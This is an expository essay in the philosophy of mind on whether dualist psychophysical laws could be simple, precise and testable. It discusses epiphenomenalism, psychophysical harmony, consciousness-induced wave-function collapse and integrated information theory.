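Some dualists would rather give up the laws. Bourget (2017), in *Anomalous Dualism*, suggests that experience and matter interact, but not through deterministic laws. Schaffer describes one version of this idea, in which every physical property acquires a random experience when it first appears in the universe and keeps it from then on. This rule would be simple because chance supplies all the details. But it would not explain why *R* goes with red rather than yellow, and Schaffer asks what would keep the pairings fixed if no law did.

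### Blurred edges

A fundamental law also has to be precise, and most descriptions of the brain are not. Schaffer notes that "measurement" is both imprecise and high-level, and that these are separate faults. A firing rate has both. It is the number of spikes divided by the time over which someone counts them. A neuron that fires 32 times in a second will fire three or four times in a tenth of a second, which gives a rate of 30 or 40. In the invented formula above, this makes the pain 4 or 6 instead of 4.4. A researcher can choose any convenient counting period, but a law of nature would need a definite one. It would also have to specify which neurons belong to the region and which molecules belong to a neuron.

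One solution is for the exact law to use some precise physical quantity that the firing rate only approximates. The vagueness of "C-fibre firing" would then be harmless, just as the blurred edges of clouds cause no trouble for the laws that govern their molecules. But if experience begins only when the quantity reaches a certain value, the law has to include that value as a further unexplained number. If experience fades to nothing as the quantity falls to zero, the law needs no such number, but then anything with a little of the quantity has a little experience, as Chalmers's thermostat might.

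Vagueness is less of a problem for physicalists in one way, because they can treat "pain" like "bald", a word people use without having settled every case. There may then be no fact about whether a snail is in pain. Many people find this hard to accept about experience, because it seems a snail must feel either something or nothing. A dualist who holds that the psychophysical law is precise can agree with them.

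Dualists and physicalists both have trouble with the brain's exact boundaries. Consider Anna's brain, and then everything in it except one atom at the surface. The two objects are almost exactly alike, and there are billions of others like them. If, by law, anything with the right organization feels pain, then all of these objects seem to feel pain. To prevent this, a dualist has to add a clause that picks out one object, which makes her law longer. Integrated information theory has such a clause: of several overlapping systems, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. A physicalist can say that our word "pain" applies to the state of only one of these objects, even though we haven't settled which. But Pautz points out that whenever someone is in pain, they then also have countless states almost identical to the pain that are not experiences at all. He considers this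 a disadvantage of the view.

### Discoveries that would help

The history of chemistry suggests what evidence for simple laws might look like. In 1869 chemists knew 63 elements, each with its own colour, density and melting point, and this variety could easily have seemed to have no deeper explanation. Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table and left gaps for ones that nobody had found. Chemists discovered several of these within twenty years. Physicists later found that a single whole number, the number of protons in the nucleus, determines an element's place in the table.

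A comparable discovery about experience would start with an arrangement of experiences from several senses, based only on comparisons among them. Chalmers's view would gain support if this arrangement matched some physical quantity in the brain, and especially if a gap in it correctly predicted an experience that nobody had yet had. That would answer Adams, who denies that any such arrangement exists. A more modest success would be a formula fitted to colour that also predicted, with no new constants, which smells resemble each other. This would show that one rule can cover the structure of more than one sense, though it would not explain why smells differ in quality from colours.

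It would count against Chalmers if the best formula for each sense had its own form and constants, and grew longer as researchers collected more data. It would be worse for him if two kinds of experience as different as hues and notes had exactly the same structure, both in experience and in the accompanying brain processes. A law that took only that structure as input would have to give two different outputs for the same input, so it would need another input, such as how those processes are connected to the rest of the brain or what they are made of.

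## What do the laws leave for experience to do?

On Chalmers's view, the psychophysical laws run only from the physical to experience, and physics is causally closed. This seems to leave experience without any effects. When Anna touches a hot stove, activity in her nerves and brain makes her pull her hand away, and by a psychophysical law the same activity comes with pain. The pain itself appears to play no part in moving her hand. Philosophers call the view that experience has no physical effects epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley defended it in 1874, comparing consciousness to a steam locomotive's whistle, which the engine produces but which does not help drive it.

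Chalmers sets out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Every physical event in our world has a sufficient physical cause.
2. There is a possible world with the same physical events and the same physical causes, but no experience.
3. So physical causes alone are enough to produce every movement that anyone makes in our world.
4. So experience is not needed to cause any of those movements.

Chalmers does not fully accept that experience is powerless, because he thinks causation is poorly understood. He finds it implausible that causing something is just being regularly followed by it, since identical twins regularly have the same hair colour and neither twin's hair causes the other's. On that view, pain would cause withdrawal simply because people regularly withdraw from what hurts them. He is more drawn to Russellian monism, which would let experience help cause what matter causes.

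### Two causes for one movement

Perhaps the pain and the brain process both cause Anna's hand to move. Most philosophers distrust this idea, because it seems to require a huge coincidence every time anyone acts. White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, argues that it requires no such coincidence. When a firing squad kills a prisoner, any one of the shots might have been enough, and each soldier could have fired without the others. If deaths regularly had several independent causes at the same moment, we would want to know why. But when a baseball breaks a fragile window, nobody is surprised that the left half of the ball might also have been enough, because the ball cannot hit the window without its left half.

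White suggests that pain and its physical basis are connected in a similar way. An ordinary law of nature may not be strong enough to do this, so he argues that the psychophysical laws hold in every possible world where the relevant properties exist. He relies on dispositional essentialism, the view that some basic properties have their powers by nature. On this view, nothing could be negative charge unless it attracted positive charge. White sees no reason to exclude the power to produce experience from the powers that physical properties have by nature. He is still a dualist, because he takes pain to be distinct from the brain process that necessitates it.

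Chalmers could describe a world with "scharge" in place of charge, where scharge attracts and repels exactly as charge does but never helps to produce an experience. White could reply that this world is not a physical duplicate of ours, since it has no charge. But physicists there would get the same results, and people would still pull their hands away from stoves. White's view removes the coincidence between the two causes, but it does not by itself establish that pain contributes anything to the movement, which he treats as a separate question.

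### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

Chalmers thinks that even if experience is a cause in some subtle way, it is irrelevant to explaining behaviour. A scientist could explain Anna's withdrawal completely without mentioning pain or implying that she feels any. He considers this counterintuitive but not very troubling, since we can mention the brain's detection of the injury instead.

Anna might say "That's red" about the tomato, but she might also talk about experience itself, saying "I'm having a red sensation" or "Sensations are mysterious". Physicists could in principle explain all her movements, including these remarks, without mentioning experience. This is much stranger when the remarks are about experience.

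Chalmers makes the point with his zombie twin, who writes the same book, says he loves deep greens and purples, and argues with zombie materialists, who are right about their world. Whatever explains why the twin types his sentences also explains why Chalmers types the same ones.

Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment, and derives it from four claims that he accepts:

1. The physical world is causally closed.
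2. Judgments about experience follow logically from the physical facts. (By a "judgment" he means a state defined by what it does, such as leading someone to say "I am in pain".)
3. Experience does not follow logically from the physical facts.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that our judgment that we are conscious has a physical explanation, and claim 3 implies that this explanation does not involve consciousness. This is hard to reconcile with claim 4, because when we know something, the fact we know usually helps to explain why we believe it. Astronomers believe in stars partly because there are stars. If we can explain belief in UFOs without supposing that any exist, we take this as a reason to doubt the belief. Illusionists apply the same reasoning to consciousness.

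A neuroscientist could explain someone's behaviour without using the word "memory", but a full description of the neurons would still include the person's memories, just as a description of a man as male and unmarried includes his being a bachelor. On Chalmers's view, no description of neurons includes experience in this way, so an explanation of behaviour can leave out experience in a way that it can't leave out memory.

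The physicist Avshalom Elitzur concluded from the paradox that the laws of physics are incomplete and that consciousness affects matter. He suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false. Chalmers replies that giving up causal closure does not help. For example, the neurophysiologist John Eccles proposed that mental units called "psychons" influence events in the brain. If Eccles were right, we could still describe how psychons affect one another and the neurons without mentioning experience. We could then imagine zombies that had psychons as well as brains, and whose psychons did all the same things without involving any experience.

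### Knowing about one's own pain

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker used considerations like these to argue that zombies are impossible. If zombies were possible, they would have the same means of introspection as we do, which would lead them to believe they were conscious. We could not then know through introspection that we are not zombies. Shoemaker also assumed that to know about an experience, a person must have a belief caused by that experience.

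Chalmers answers that a causal link could never give us the certainty we have about experience. Chairs cause Anna's beliefs about chairs, but she would have the same beliefs if she were a brain in a vat stimulated by a computer. Any causal chain could be missing without her noticing. She cannot be wrong in this way about whether she is conscious, because how things seem to her already includes her experience. Chalmers therefore thinks she has a more direct relation to it, which he calls "acquaintance". Her evidence that she is in pain is the pain itself. Her zombie twin forms the same judgment by the same process, but without that evidence. Chalmers replies "So what?" to the objection that she would have made the judgment anyway. The evidence she has in one case can justify her judgment there, even if she would have judged the same way in another case without it.

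Chalmers gives a similar answer to people who think we can refer only to things that affect us. The phrase "the largest star in the universe" refers to a star even if that star has never affected the speaker. Memory requires a causal connection over time, but he thinks a connection between the brain state that accompanied the old experience and the present brain state is enough.

He also thinks an experience can be part of a belief's content. Suppose that Anna and a physical duplicate of her have inverted colour experiences, and each looks at a tomato and thinks "Red things look like *this*." Their brains are in the same state, but they believe different things. A zombie would lack both beliefs, in the full sense of "belief". Without the experience, then, Anna would have said the same words but would not have believed quite the same thing.

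Robert Kirk, who had once used zombies against physicalism, later rejected them largely because of this problem. We notice our experiences, attend to them and compare them, and Kirk argued that we could not do this if they had no effect on our thinking. The objection is serious because when Anna compares today's headache with yesterday's, her brain does the comparing, using records it has kept. Chalmers's idea of acquaintance may explain why she has evidence about her headaches, but it doesn't explain how that evidence guides her judgment, and he admits that his account is only a bare outline. Even if she is justified in judging that she is in pain, she seems lucky to be right, because her brain would have produced the same judgment whatever experience the laws had paired with it.

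### Two laws for pain and pleasure

Her luck extends well beyond judgments. In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett use the title phrase for the strikingly fortunate ways in which experiences match behaviour, reports and one another. Pain gives a person a reason to avoid what causes it, and the brain state that comes with pain makes her avoid it. An experience of something round gives her a reason to believe that something round is in front of her, and the accompanying brain state makes her curve her fingers to pick it up. If experiences and brain states are distinct, and only laws of nature connect them, nothing seems to guarantee this fit.

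The simplest illustration uses two laws that differ only in a sign. Let *a* measure how strongly a brain state drives someone away from a thing, with a negative value if it draws her towards the thing. Let *v* measure how pleasant the accompanying experience is, with a negative value if it is unpleasant. Here are two possible laws:

Law A: *v* = −*a*

Law B: *v* = *a*

With invented numbers, Anna's day would go like this.

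| Event | *a* | What Anna does | *v* under Law A | *v* under Law B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She touches a stove | 5 | Pulls away and says "That hurts" | −5 | 5 |
| She eats a strawberry | −3 | Takes another and says "Delicious" | 3 | −3 |

Law A resembles the law we seem to have. Under Law B, Anna behaves exactly the same way, but she flees from pleasure and keeps eating strawberries that taste horrible to her. Law B is no more complicated than Law A. If we had measured attraction instead of avoidance, Law A would have been the one without the minus sign.

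Natural selection explains why injuries produce a high value of *a*, since animals that did not avoid injury left fewer offspring. It does not explain why Law A holds. The same explanation would work under Law B, because survival depends on *a*, not *v*. A biologist who says that injuries hurt because pain protects us assumes that pain goes with avoidance, which is reasonable in biology but is what needs explaining here.

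The argument also does not require complicated laws. Adams's and Swinburne's arguments for God needed long lists of brute pairings, but this one needs only a single sign.

Under Law B, Anna would still say that her feelings fitted her behaviour perfectly, and philosophers in her world would publish the same papers about harmony. Observing behaviour therefore could not establish that our laws are harmonious. Our only evidence is our acquaintance with our own pains and pleasures, so anyone who rejects Chalmers's account of self-knowledge may doubt that there is anything to explain. A physicalist who defines pain as whatever state leads to avoidance can dismiss Law B as a contradiction. Cutter and Crummett still think that most physicalists grant enough for their argument to work.

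One could also resist the puzzle by saying that pain is bad only because we avoid it. Then nothing would be wrong with Anna's life under Law B, since the feeling she had at the stove would be bad for her and the taste of the strawberry good. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining a mind with no body or behaviour that has exactly the experiences of someone being tortured. Its experience still seems bad. This reply is persuasive if feelings themselves can be good or bad. Someone who denies that would still have to explain some of the fit, such as why people report more intense pains as more intense.

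### Explaining the fit

Cutter and Crummett explain harmony by theism. A god who cared about conscious creatures would have reason to choose Law A over Law B, but if nothing in the universe is directed towards value, Law A seems no more likely than Law B. They acknowledge that other hypotheses might explain harmony just as well, such as a less than perfect creator, or Thomas Nagel's suggestion that nature tends towards what is valuable.

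A kind god, however, could have done better, for example by choosing a law that agrees with Law A about pleasure but makes every pain a hundred times weaker. If the physical world is causally closed, Anna would pull her hand away from the stove just as quickly under this law, and she would hardly suffer. On the assumptions that make harmony puzzling, the intensity of pain does not protect anyone. Theists can reply that there is value in strong avoidance coming with strong feeling, but it is hard to believe that this value justifies the agony of a burn.

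Saad (2022), in *Harmony in a panpsychist world*, argues that harmony supports panpsychism. If only animals are conscious, most of the connections we know of between experiences and other states are harmonious, which is striking. If nearly everything is conscious, these connections are a small part of a much larger collection, most of which is not harmonious. Panpsychism would not explain why ours are harmonious, but it would make their harmony less surprising, just as a monkey typing a sonnet would be less surprising if we learned that countless monkeys had been typing for a very long time. Saad does not say how confident we should be in panpsychism overall.

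How much this helps depends on how many laws there are. Having many monkeys makes a sonnet more likely because each types independently. If there are a great many separate psychophysical laws, some are likely to be harmonious by chance. But if one simple law covers every subject, as Chalmers hopes, adding conscious electrons does not make the right sign more likely. Even with many laws, we would need to explain why the harmonious ones apply to creatures like us and not to rocks.

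Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, looks for the extra chances in other possible worlds. He supposes that all these worlds, or at least a large and varied class of them, are real and have different psychophysical laws. He argues that minds able to pursue science or philosophy would find themselves only where the laws seemed harmonious, because someone whose experiences seemed to her like random static could not take her own evidence seriously. So it is no surprise that we, who do take ours seriously, seem to live in a harmonious world. Physicists have offered similar explanations of why the constants of nature permit life, using many universes in place of possible worlds.

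The parallel is weaker for pain than for perception. If certain constants were very different, nobody would exist to notice, but Anna would still exist under Law B. She could also see and hear normally, because Law B concerns only pleasantness, and it is not obvious why she couldn't do physics. The argument also requires belief in a vast number of other worlds to make one feature of ours less surprising. Gómez-Torrente regards this as some evidence that those worlds exist, while others may see it as a drawback one must accept to keep dualism.

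If pain makes people avoid things by its very nature, as Mørch holds, Law B is impossible, and we need no god or collection of worlds to explain why the right law holds. This is the most direct explanation, and it fits how pain feels, since the connection between severe pain and wanting it to stop does not seem accidental. But her explanation requires pain to have effects, so anyone who thinks experience has no effects cannot accept it. It also requires inverted laws to be impossible, although many people find them easy to conceive. It is less convincing for perception, because an experience of a round object may justify curving one's fingers, but nothing about how the object looks seems to make them curve.

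White's necessary laws would not help in the same way. They run from physical properties to experience, so they exclude Law B only in worlds with our physical properties. We could still ask why our world lacks lookalike properties that produce the inverted experiences.

### Laws that might never apply

The actual laws could also have failed to produce any experience. Cutter and Saad, in *The Problem of Nomological Harmony*, raise this problem for laws in general. A universe could begin in a state that none of its laws covered, for instance if its only law concerned charged particles and it contained none. Nothing further would happen, and the universe would be, in their word, "stillborn". Schmid (2026), in *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, extends the problem to consciousness and asks why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe closely enough to yield conscious experiences.

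Suppose the only psychophysical law is that any process in which the quantity *F* exceeds 100 comes with experience. If *F* never rises above 90 anywhere, the law is true but never applies, and everyone is a zombie. Chalmers allows that the laws may have applied to nothing for a long time, until suitable brains evolved. Schmid asks why they ever came to apply to anything.

The possible answers largely repeat those given for the fit between pain and avoidance, but Schmid finds that several face new difficulties. A designer could have matched the laws to the universe, or there could be many universes, some of which match. On David Hume's view, laws only summarize what happens, so there would be no law about something that never happens. That solves the problem, but it leaves the laws unable to explain why there is any experience. Panpsychists can answer more easily, because if the law takes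 as its input something that all matter has, it will apply wherever there is matter. This gives laws with very general inputs, such as information, a modest advantage over laws about brains.

### Letting consciousness collapse the wave function

The laws discussed so far run from matter to experience. *Consciousness and the Collapse of the Wave Function* (Chalmers and McQueen 2021) explores laws that also run from experience to matter. It starts from the measurement problem in quantum mechanics. An electron can be in a superposition of two locations, with no definite location, but anyone who measures its location finds it in one place. In the standard theory, the electron's wave function obeys the Schrödinger equation except when a measurement collapses it, but the theory leaves open what counts as a measurement. In 1961 the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested that consciousness causes the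 collapse.

Physicists have mostly rejected this idea because it seems to require dualism, while philosophers have mostly rejected laws from experience to matter because they think physics leaves no gap for experience to fill. Chalmers and McQueen point out that each side relies on the other, since collapse looks like such a gap. They want to find out whether anyone can state the idea precisely enough to test. They do not endorse it, and both have considerable sympathy with rival interpretations without collapse.

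Their basic idea is that consciousness resists superposition. Suppose an electron is in a superposition of being at *a* and being at *b*, and Anna reads a detector that registers its location.

1. The detector interacts with the electron and enters a superposition of registering *a* and registering *b*.
2. Light from the detector reaches Anna's eye, and the superposition spreads to her eye and the early stages of her visual system.
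3. It reaches the brain processes that determine what she experiences. By a psychophysical law, she would now be in a superposition of seeing *a* and seeing *b*.
4. Because experience resists superposition, she comes to have one definite experience. The probabilities are those that quantum mechanics ordinarily gives.
5. Her brain, the detector and the electron are all linked to that experience, so they collapse to the matching result.

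The simplest version of this proposal forbids superpositions of experience altogether, and it fails because of the quantum Zeno effect. A quantum system cannot jump smoothly from one definite state to another. It has to pass through superpositions of the two, and frequent measurements keep sending it back to where it started. As a simplified example, suppose that Anna is in a dreamless sleep, and that after an hour without measurements she would certainly be awake. If someone makes *n* evenly spaced measurements during the hour, the probability that all of them find her asleep is

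[cos²(90°/*n*)]*ⁿ*.

This probability is 25 per cent with two measurements, 78 per cent with ten, and 98 per cent with a hundred. A ban on superpositions works like continuous measurement, so the probability becomes 100 per cent. Nobody would ever wake from a nap, and if the early universe contained no consciousness, none could ever have appeared.

Chalmers and McQueen therefore let experience enter superpositions but make these unstable. They borrow the mathematics from Philip Pearle, a physicist who developed a theory in which collapse happens gradually and without observers. Pearle compares collapse to a game between two gamblers, one with $60 and the other with $40, who toss a coin for a dollar at a time until one of them has everything. The first gambler wins 60 per cent of such games. In the same way, the parts of a superposition gain and lose at random until one takes over, and its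 chance of winning is the probability that quantum mechanics assigned to it at the start. The general equation is

d*ψ* = [−*iH* d*t* + √*λ* (*A* − ⟨*A*⟩) d*W* − (*λ*/2)(*A* − ⟨*A*⟩)² d*t*] *ψ*.

Here *ψ* is the wave function, and the term with *H* gives the ordinary Schrödinger change. *A* represents the quantity that resists superposition, ⟨*A*⟩ is its average value, d*W* is random noise, and *λ* sets the speed of collapse. When *A* has a definite value, it equals its average, so the last two terms vanish and only the ordinary change remains.

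To use this equation, Chalmers and McQueen need a physical quantity that corresponds to experience. They use the "Q-shape" from integrated information theory, a mathematical description of how a system's information is integrated. According to the theory, it corresponds to the whole of the system's experience. The more two Q-shapes differ, the faster a superposition of them collapses. The amount of integrated information, Φ, is not enough, because seeing green and seeing blue might involve the same amount, and then nothing would stop Anna from being in a superposition of the two. Okon and Sebastián (2018) do use Φ in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, and think that such cases would be extremely rare because of the way large systems interact with their surroundings.

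### Testing for collapse

The proposal's predictions differ from those of standard quantum mechanics. A system in a superposition can produce interference, as when a single particle passes through two slits and contributes to a striped pattern. If the system collapses, the interference disappears. Physicists could therefore, in principle, test whether a worm, a dog or a computer can collapse a wave function, but anything so large is extremely hard to isolate. By 2019 the largest objects to have shown interference were molecules of about 2,000 atoms.

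Quantum computers offer an easier test, because integrated information theory attributes a little consciousness to very simple systems. One such system is a pair of units that constantly swap states, so each is on if the other was just on. The pair has a Φ of 1, and its Q-shape is different when one unit is on than when both are off. Chalmers and McQueen call a superposition of these two conditions "Schrödinger's dyad". If physicists built one and found the usual interference, they would refute the combination of integrated information theory and rapid collapse by consciousness.

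Physicists had already built something similar in 2016, a quantum gate that either swaps two bits or leaves them alone. It achieved superposition, but its parts do not feed back into each other, so its Φ is probably zero and the result does not count as a test. Chalmers and McQueen suggest a design using trapped ions that might supply the feedback. They expect the superposition to survive, and say it would be foolhardy to bet against larger and larger ones. A defender could then say that consciousness requires a higher Φ, that collapse is slow, or that integrated information theory is false. These replies make the general idea hard to refute, although each precise version is testable.

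The existing results are already a problem for panpsychists. If electrons were conscious in virtue of their position and consciousness caused rapid collapse, physicists would never have seen electrons interfere. Saad's explanation of harmony is therefore hard to combine with this account of what experience does.

It is also doubtful that collapse gives experience the right kind of causal role. Consciousness would cause a collapse, but the outcome would still be random, with the usual quantum probabilities. Anna's pain would not make her any more likely to pull her hand away than quantum mechanics already implied. Chalmers raised this worry in 1996, when he rejected the idea that consciousness causes collapse. His argument about psychons also applies. We can describe a world where physical Q-shapes resist superposition and nobody experiences anything, and a materialist could accept the same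 collapse law without referring to nonphysical experience. So the proposal might make experience a cause, but it would not resolve the paradox of phenomenal judgment.

### Loaded dice

Experience would have more to do if it changed the probabilities themselves. Eccles had proposed something like this, and Chalmers pointed out that one could in principle test it by simulating a brain with truly random events in place of the choices experience supposedly makes. If Eccles were right, the simulated person should behave less sensibly and perhaps stop saying things like "I am seeing red now." Chalmers thought this very unlikely.

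The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent is more open to new physics. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, Kent (2026) has a strong hunch that experiments will one day reveal a deeper theory beneath quantum mechanics, and he finds it plausible that this theory will include new laws for how things change over time. In one class of theories he has studied, apparently random quantum events are collectively biased towards some histories of the universe and away from others. He proposes to look for this bias in cosmology, not in brains. He is also sceptical of the best-known collapse models, including Pearle's, because experiments have tightly constrained them. Those experiments do not directly rule out a collapse of Q-shapes, but they make the model that Chalmers and McQueen adapted less promising.

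Kent takes his reason for thinking that consciousness has effects from William James, who argued that if experience did nothing, it would be very odd that our pleasures and pains appear so well suited to keeping us alive. Kent mentions a proposal by others to test the argument's implications by looking for departures from quantum theory on a quantum computer, but he admits that he is still struggling to sketch a positive account.

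James's argument is weaker than it looks. If a law made pleasant experiences, rather than unpleasant ones, increase the likelihood of avoidance, natural selection would favour animals that found injuries pleasant, because they would avoid injuries and survive. They would avoid pleasure, as Anna does under Law B. This example supports Saad's conclusion that harmony is no special problem for epiphenomenalists. The claim that experience has effects explains harmony only if experience must have the right effects, as Mørch believes pain must. Selection could then explain why injuries hurt, since an animal that enjoyed them would seek them out.

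## Could such laws be found and tested?

Nobody has an instrument that detects experience, whether or not experience has effects. A physicist can measure charge with an electrometer, but a brain scanner would give the same readings for Anna as for her zombie twin. Chalmers takes seriously the worry that theories of consciousness are therefore untestable and no better than pseudoscience. He answers that researchers have more evidence than this suggests, but concedes that their theories will always be more speculative than those of other sciences.

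### One person's evidence

The first source of evidence is each person's own experience. Anna knows what she sees when she looks at a tomato, and with a good enough scanner she could find out what her brain was doing at the time. In *How Can We Construct a Science of Consciousness?*, Chalmers (2004) imagines Robinson Crusoe alone with the latest brain-imaging equipment, and thinks Crusoe could make considerable progress. He could certainly refute some proposed laws. If a law implied that stimulating a certain patch of his visual cortex would make him see blue, but he saw red, the law would be false.

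Crusoe's data would also fit many other laws, including that only he is conscious, that everything is conscious, and that consciousness requires a particular biochemistry. They may even fit the theory that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. Chalmers, writing in 1995, could not have refuted that theory by remembering 1994, because an unconscious year might have left the same traces in his brain.

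Chalmers rejects such theories as arbitrary, as he does laws that require an X-factor. He assumes that the laws are the same at all times and places, and that experience depends on the internal state of the organism. He also assumes that details such as the arrangement of molecules inside a neuron don't matter unless they affect how the neuron works. This last assumption is more open to dispute than the others, because someone who thinks that experience depends on biochemistry would deny it.

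Researchers have to use simplicity to settle whatever these assumptions leave open. Chalmers thinks untestability would become a serious problem only if two equally simple theories fitted all the data, and that it is premature to worry about this when nobody has even one such theory. But the method works only if the true laws are fairly simple. If the laws for smells and tastes need hundreds of separate clauses, a researcher who always prefers the shorter theory will keep choosing a false one.

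### Bridging principles

To learn about other people's experiences, a researcher usually asks them, and she must assume that their reports are mostly accurate. Chalmers calls this assumption a bridging principle because it lets her infer experience from something she can observe. No experiment can check it independently, since she would need another way to observe the experiences to compare them with the reports. Work on animals requires further assumptions. In 1989 Nikos Logothetis and Jeffrey Schall studied monkeys that had learned to signal which way something was moving. They took the signals as evidence of what the monkeys saw, and so assumed that a monkey consciously sees whatever it can use to control its behaviour in this way.

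Chalmers's own bridging principle is that experience accompanies awareness, his term for the direct availability of information for controlling behaviour. A search for the brain process behind experience then takes this form:

1. Experience accompanies awareness.
2. In human beings, process *N* makes information available in this way.
3. So in human beings, *N* goes with experience.

Experiments support only the second line. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested in 1990 that experience is based on a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second in the cortex, which they thought might bind information together and place it in working memory. Chalmers points out that the hypothesis would lose all its support if the rhythm turned out to have nothing to do with what people can report or act on. For the same reason, finding the rhythm in a system without awareness would not be evidence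 that the system had experiences.

Dennett recommends almost the same procedure. He would take the first line to state what "conscious" means, whereas Chalmers takes it to be a law of nature. They could still agree about every experiment, so the method can identify *N* without settling whether there is a psychophysical law.

Chalmers compares trusting people's reports of their experiences to a physicist trusting her senses. She cannot prove that an external world exists or that perception reveals it, but physics depends on both assumptions. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists can check someone's reading of a dial by looking at it themselves, but nobody can check a report of a headache by observing the other person's pain.

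Researchers can still check reports indirectly. Some people say they see printed numbers in colour, for example every 2 as red and every 5 as green. In 2001 V. S. Ramachandran and Edward Hubbard found that certain patterns made of such symbols stood out to these people, as a patch of red stands out from green, but not to others. This is good evidence that they are not just reporting a learned association. But it supports their reports by connecting them with other behaviour, so it would also support the reports of a zombie with the same abilities.

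### From correlations to principles

In 2004 Chalmers set out six projects for a science of consciousness. The first is to explain behaviour and other functions, such as how the brain combines information about an object's colour and shape. The second is to compare conscious and unconscious versions of the same task. There is evidence, for instance, that people can process the meaning of a single word without consciously seeing it, but not the meaning of a complex expression. The third is to describe in detail what people experience, and the fourth is to find the brain processes that go with it. The fifth is to combine the separate correlations into general principles, and the sixth is to infer the fundamental principles that underlie these.

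Most progress so far has been in the fourth project. If an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, people usually see first one picture and then the other, although neither picture changes. Logothetis trained monkeys to signal these switches and recorded from their neurons as they did so. Activity in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex, mostly followed the pictures. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage, followed what the monkeys signalled they saw. This makes the later area a better candidate for the basis of visual experience.

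Such work is slow partly because the best evidence about experience and the best evidence about the brain come from different subjects. People can describe their experiences, but researchers can seldom record from single neurons in people. They can do this more easily in monkeys, which cannot describe their experiences. People are also poor at describing the finer details of experience, especially outside the focus of attention, because attending to something may change how it is experienced. In the nineteenth century, psychologists who relied on trained introspection could not agree on what their subjects found, and their programme collapsed.

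The step from the fifth project to the sixth is harder in another way, because nearly all the evidence comes from humans and a few other animals with similar brains. Two fundamental principles could make the same predictions about all of these and different predictions about flies, computers and thermostats. More human data would not help anyone choose between the two principles.

### Writing the law down

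Chalmers also lists a more basic obstacle, the lack of a good notation for experience. A law of the kind he wants would need one, just as Newton's laws need numbers for position and velocity. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, the mathematician Kleiner (2019) tries to work out what any precise theory of this kind must contain.

It needs a set *P* of possible physical states, taken from some physical theory, and a set *E* that represents possible experiences. With *n* subjects, a history of the world assigns to each time *t* a list

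(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *eₙ*, *p*),

where *p* is the physical state at that time and each *e* is one subject's experience. The laws pick out some histories as possible and exclude the rest. This format is very general. It covers laws that run only from brain to experience, as Chalmers's do, and also laws by which experience affects the brain.

It is hard to say what the members of *E* are. Anna and her friend Ben can agree that orange is more like red than like blue, but they cannot directly compare their experiences of red. Kleiner therefore treats the members of *E* as labels that each subject gives to their own experiences. Ben can learn how Anna's labels are related to one another, but not which experience each label refers to. If hues formed a perfectly symmetrical circle, she could rotate all her labels by 180° without changing anything she could tell him.

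Kleiner requires the laws to remain true when subjects relabel their experiences in this way, much as the laws of general relativity hold whichever coordinates a physicist uses. For example, a law might pair the brain state at position *θ* on a circle with the hue at *θ*. After Anna rotates her labels by 180°, the state at 0° comes with the hue she now calls 180°, so the law as written is false. Kleiner restores the match by rotating the brain states by 180° as well, but this works only if the physics of the brain has the same symmetry. If her brain can go from the state at 0° to the state at 90° in a second, it must also be able to go from 180° to 270° in a second.

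Theorists can state such laws exactly, but the laws do not meet Chalmers's requirement that they predict what an experience is like. In Kleiner's formalism, each subject can privately match a brain state to a particular experience, but a public law can relate brain states to experiences only up to relabelling. Adding the label "red" would not help, because one person could not know that another used the word for the same experience.

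### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory is the most developed attempt at a precise law. Tononi proposed it in 2004, and Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) presented the fourth version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. They start from features they think every conceivable experience must have. An experience exists for its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. They then look for physical systems with corresponding features, describing these features entirely by how a system's parts affect one another.

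The central claim of integrated information theory is that an experience is identical to the full structure of causes and effects within a certain kind of system. The shape of this structure determines what the experience is like. Φ, a number calculated from the structure, measures how much experience there is.

The calculation begins with how strongly a system's present state constrains its own next state. If *p* is the probability that the present state leads to a particular next state, and *q* is the average probability of that next state over all the states the system could have started in, the measure is

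*p* log₂(*p*/*q*).

In a simple example, two units swap states at every step. If the first is on and the second is off, the first will certainly be off and the second on at the next step, so *p* is 1. Only one of the four possible starting states leads to this result, so *q* is 1/4. The measure is 1 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each unit copied the other correctly only 90 per cent of the time, *p* would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the measure would fall to 0.81 × log₂ 3.24, or about 1.37 bits. A similar formula measures how well the present state reveals the previous one.

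The next step is to test whether the system does this as a whole, by cutting connections between its parts, replacing the lost influence with chance, and calculating how much difference this makes. With perfect copying, cutting one of the two connections makes one unit's next state a coin toss. The probability of the right overall result drops from 1 to 1/2, a loss of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the two units had never been connected, the cut would lose nothing, and they would not count as one system. The integrated information of a system, written φ, is the loss caused by the cut that makes the least difference.

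Albantakis and colleagues apply this to a network of three noisy units, a, B and C, of which a is off and the other two are on. They report these values:

| Candidate system | φ |
|---|---|
| a alone | 0.06 |
| a and B | 0.17 |
| a, B and C | 0.13 |

When systems overlap, only the one with the highest φ is conscious. In this example, that is the pair aB. Unit C is connected to the pair but remains part of its surroundings, and the three units together have no experience. To find out what the pair's experience is like, one works out what each part of the pair causes, what causes each part, and how these causes and effects overlap. Φ is the sum of the φ values of all the items in this structure.

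Nobody can carry out the calculation for a brain, because the number of possible groups grows too quickly with the number of units. Three units form seven groups, thirty form more than a billion, and each group can be divided in many ways.

### How good a law is it?

Chalmers wanted fundamental laws to be precise, and the theory does well by this standard. It replaces vague notions such as availability with probabilities that one could in principle measure. It also applies to any physical system, including flies and thermostats, and does not depend on a list of brain areas.

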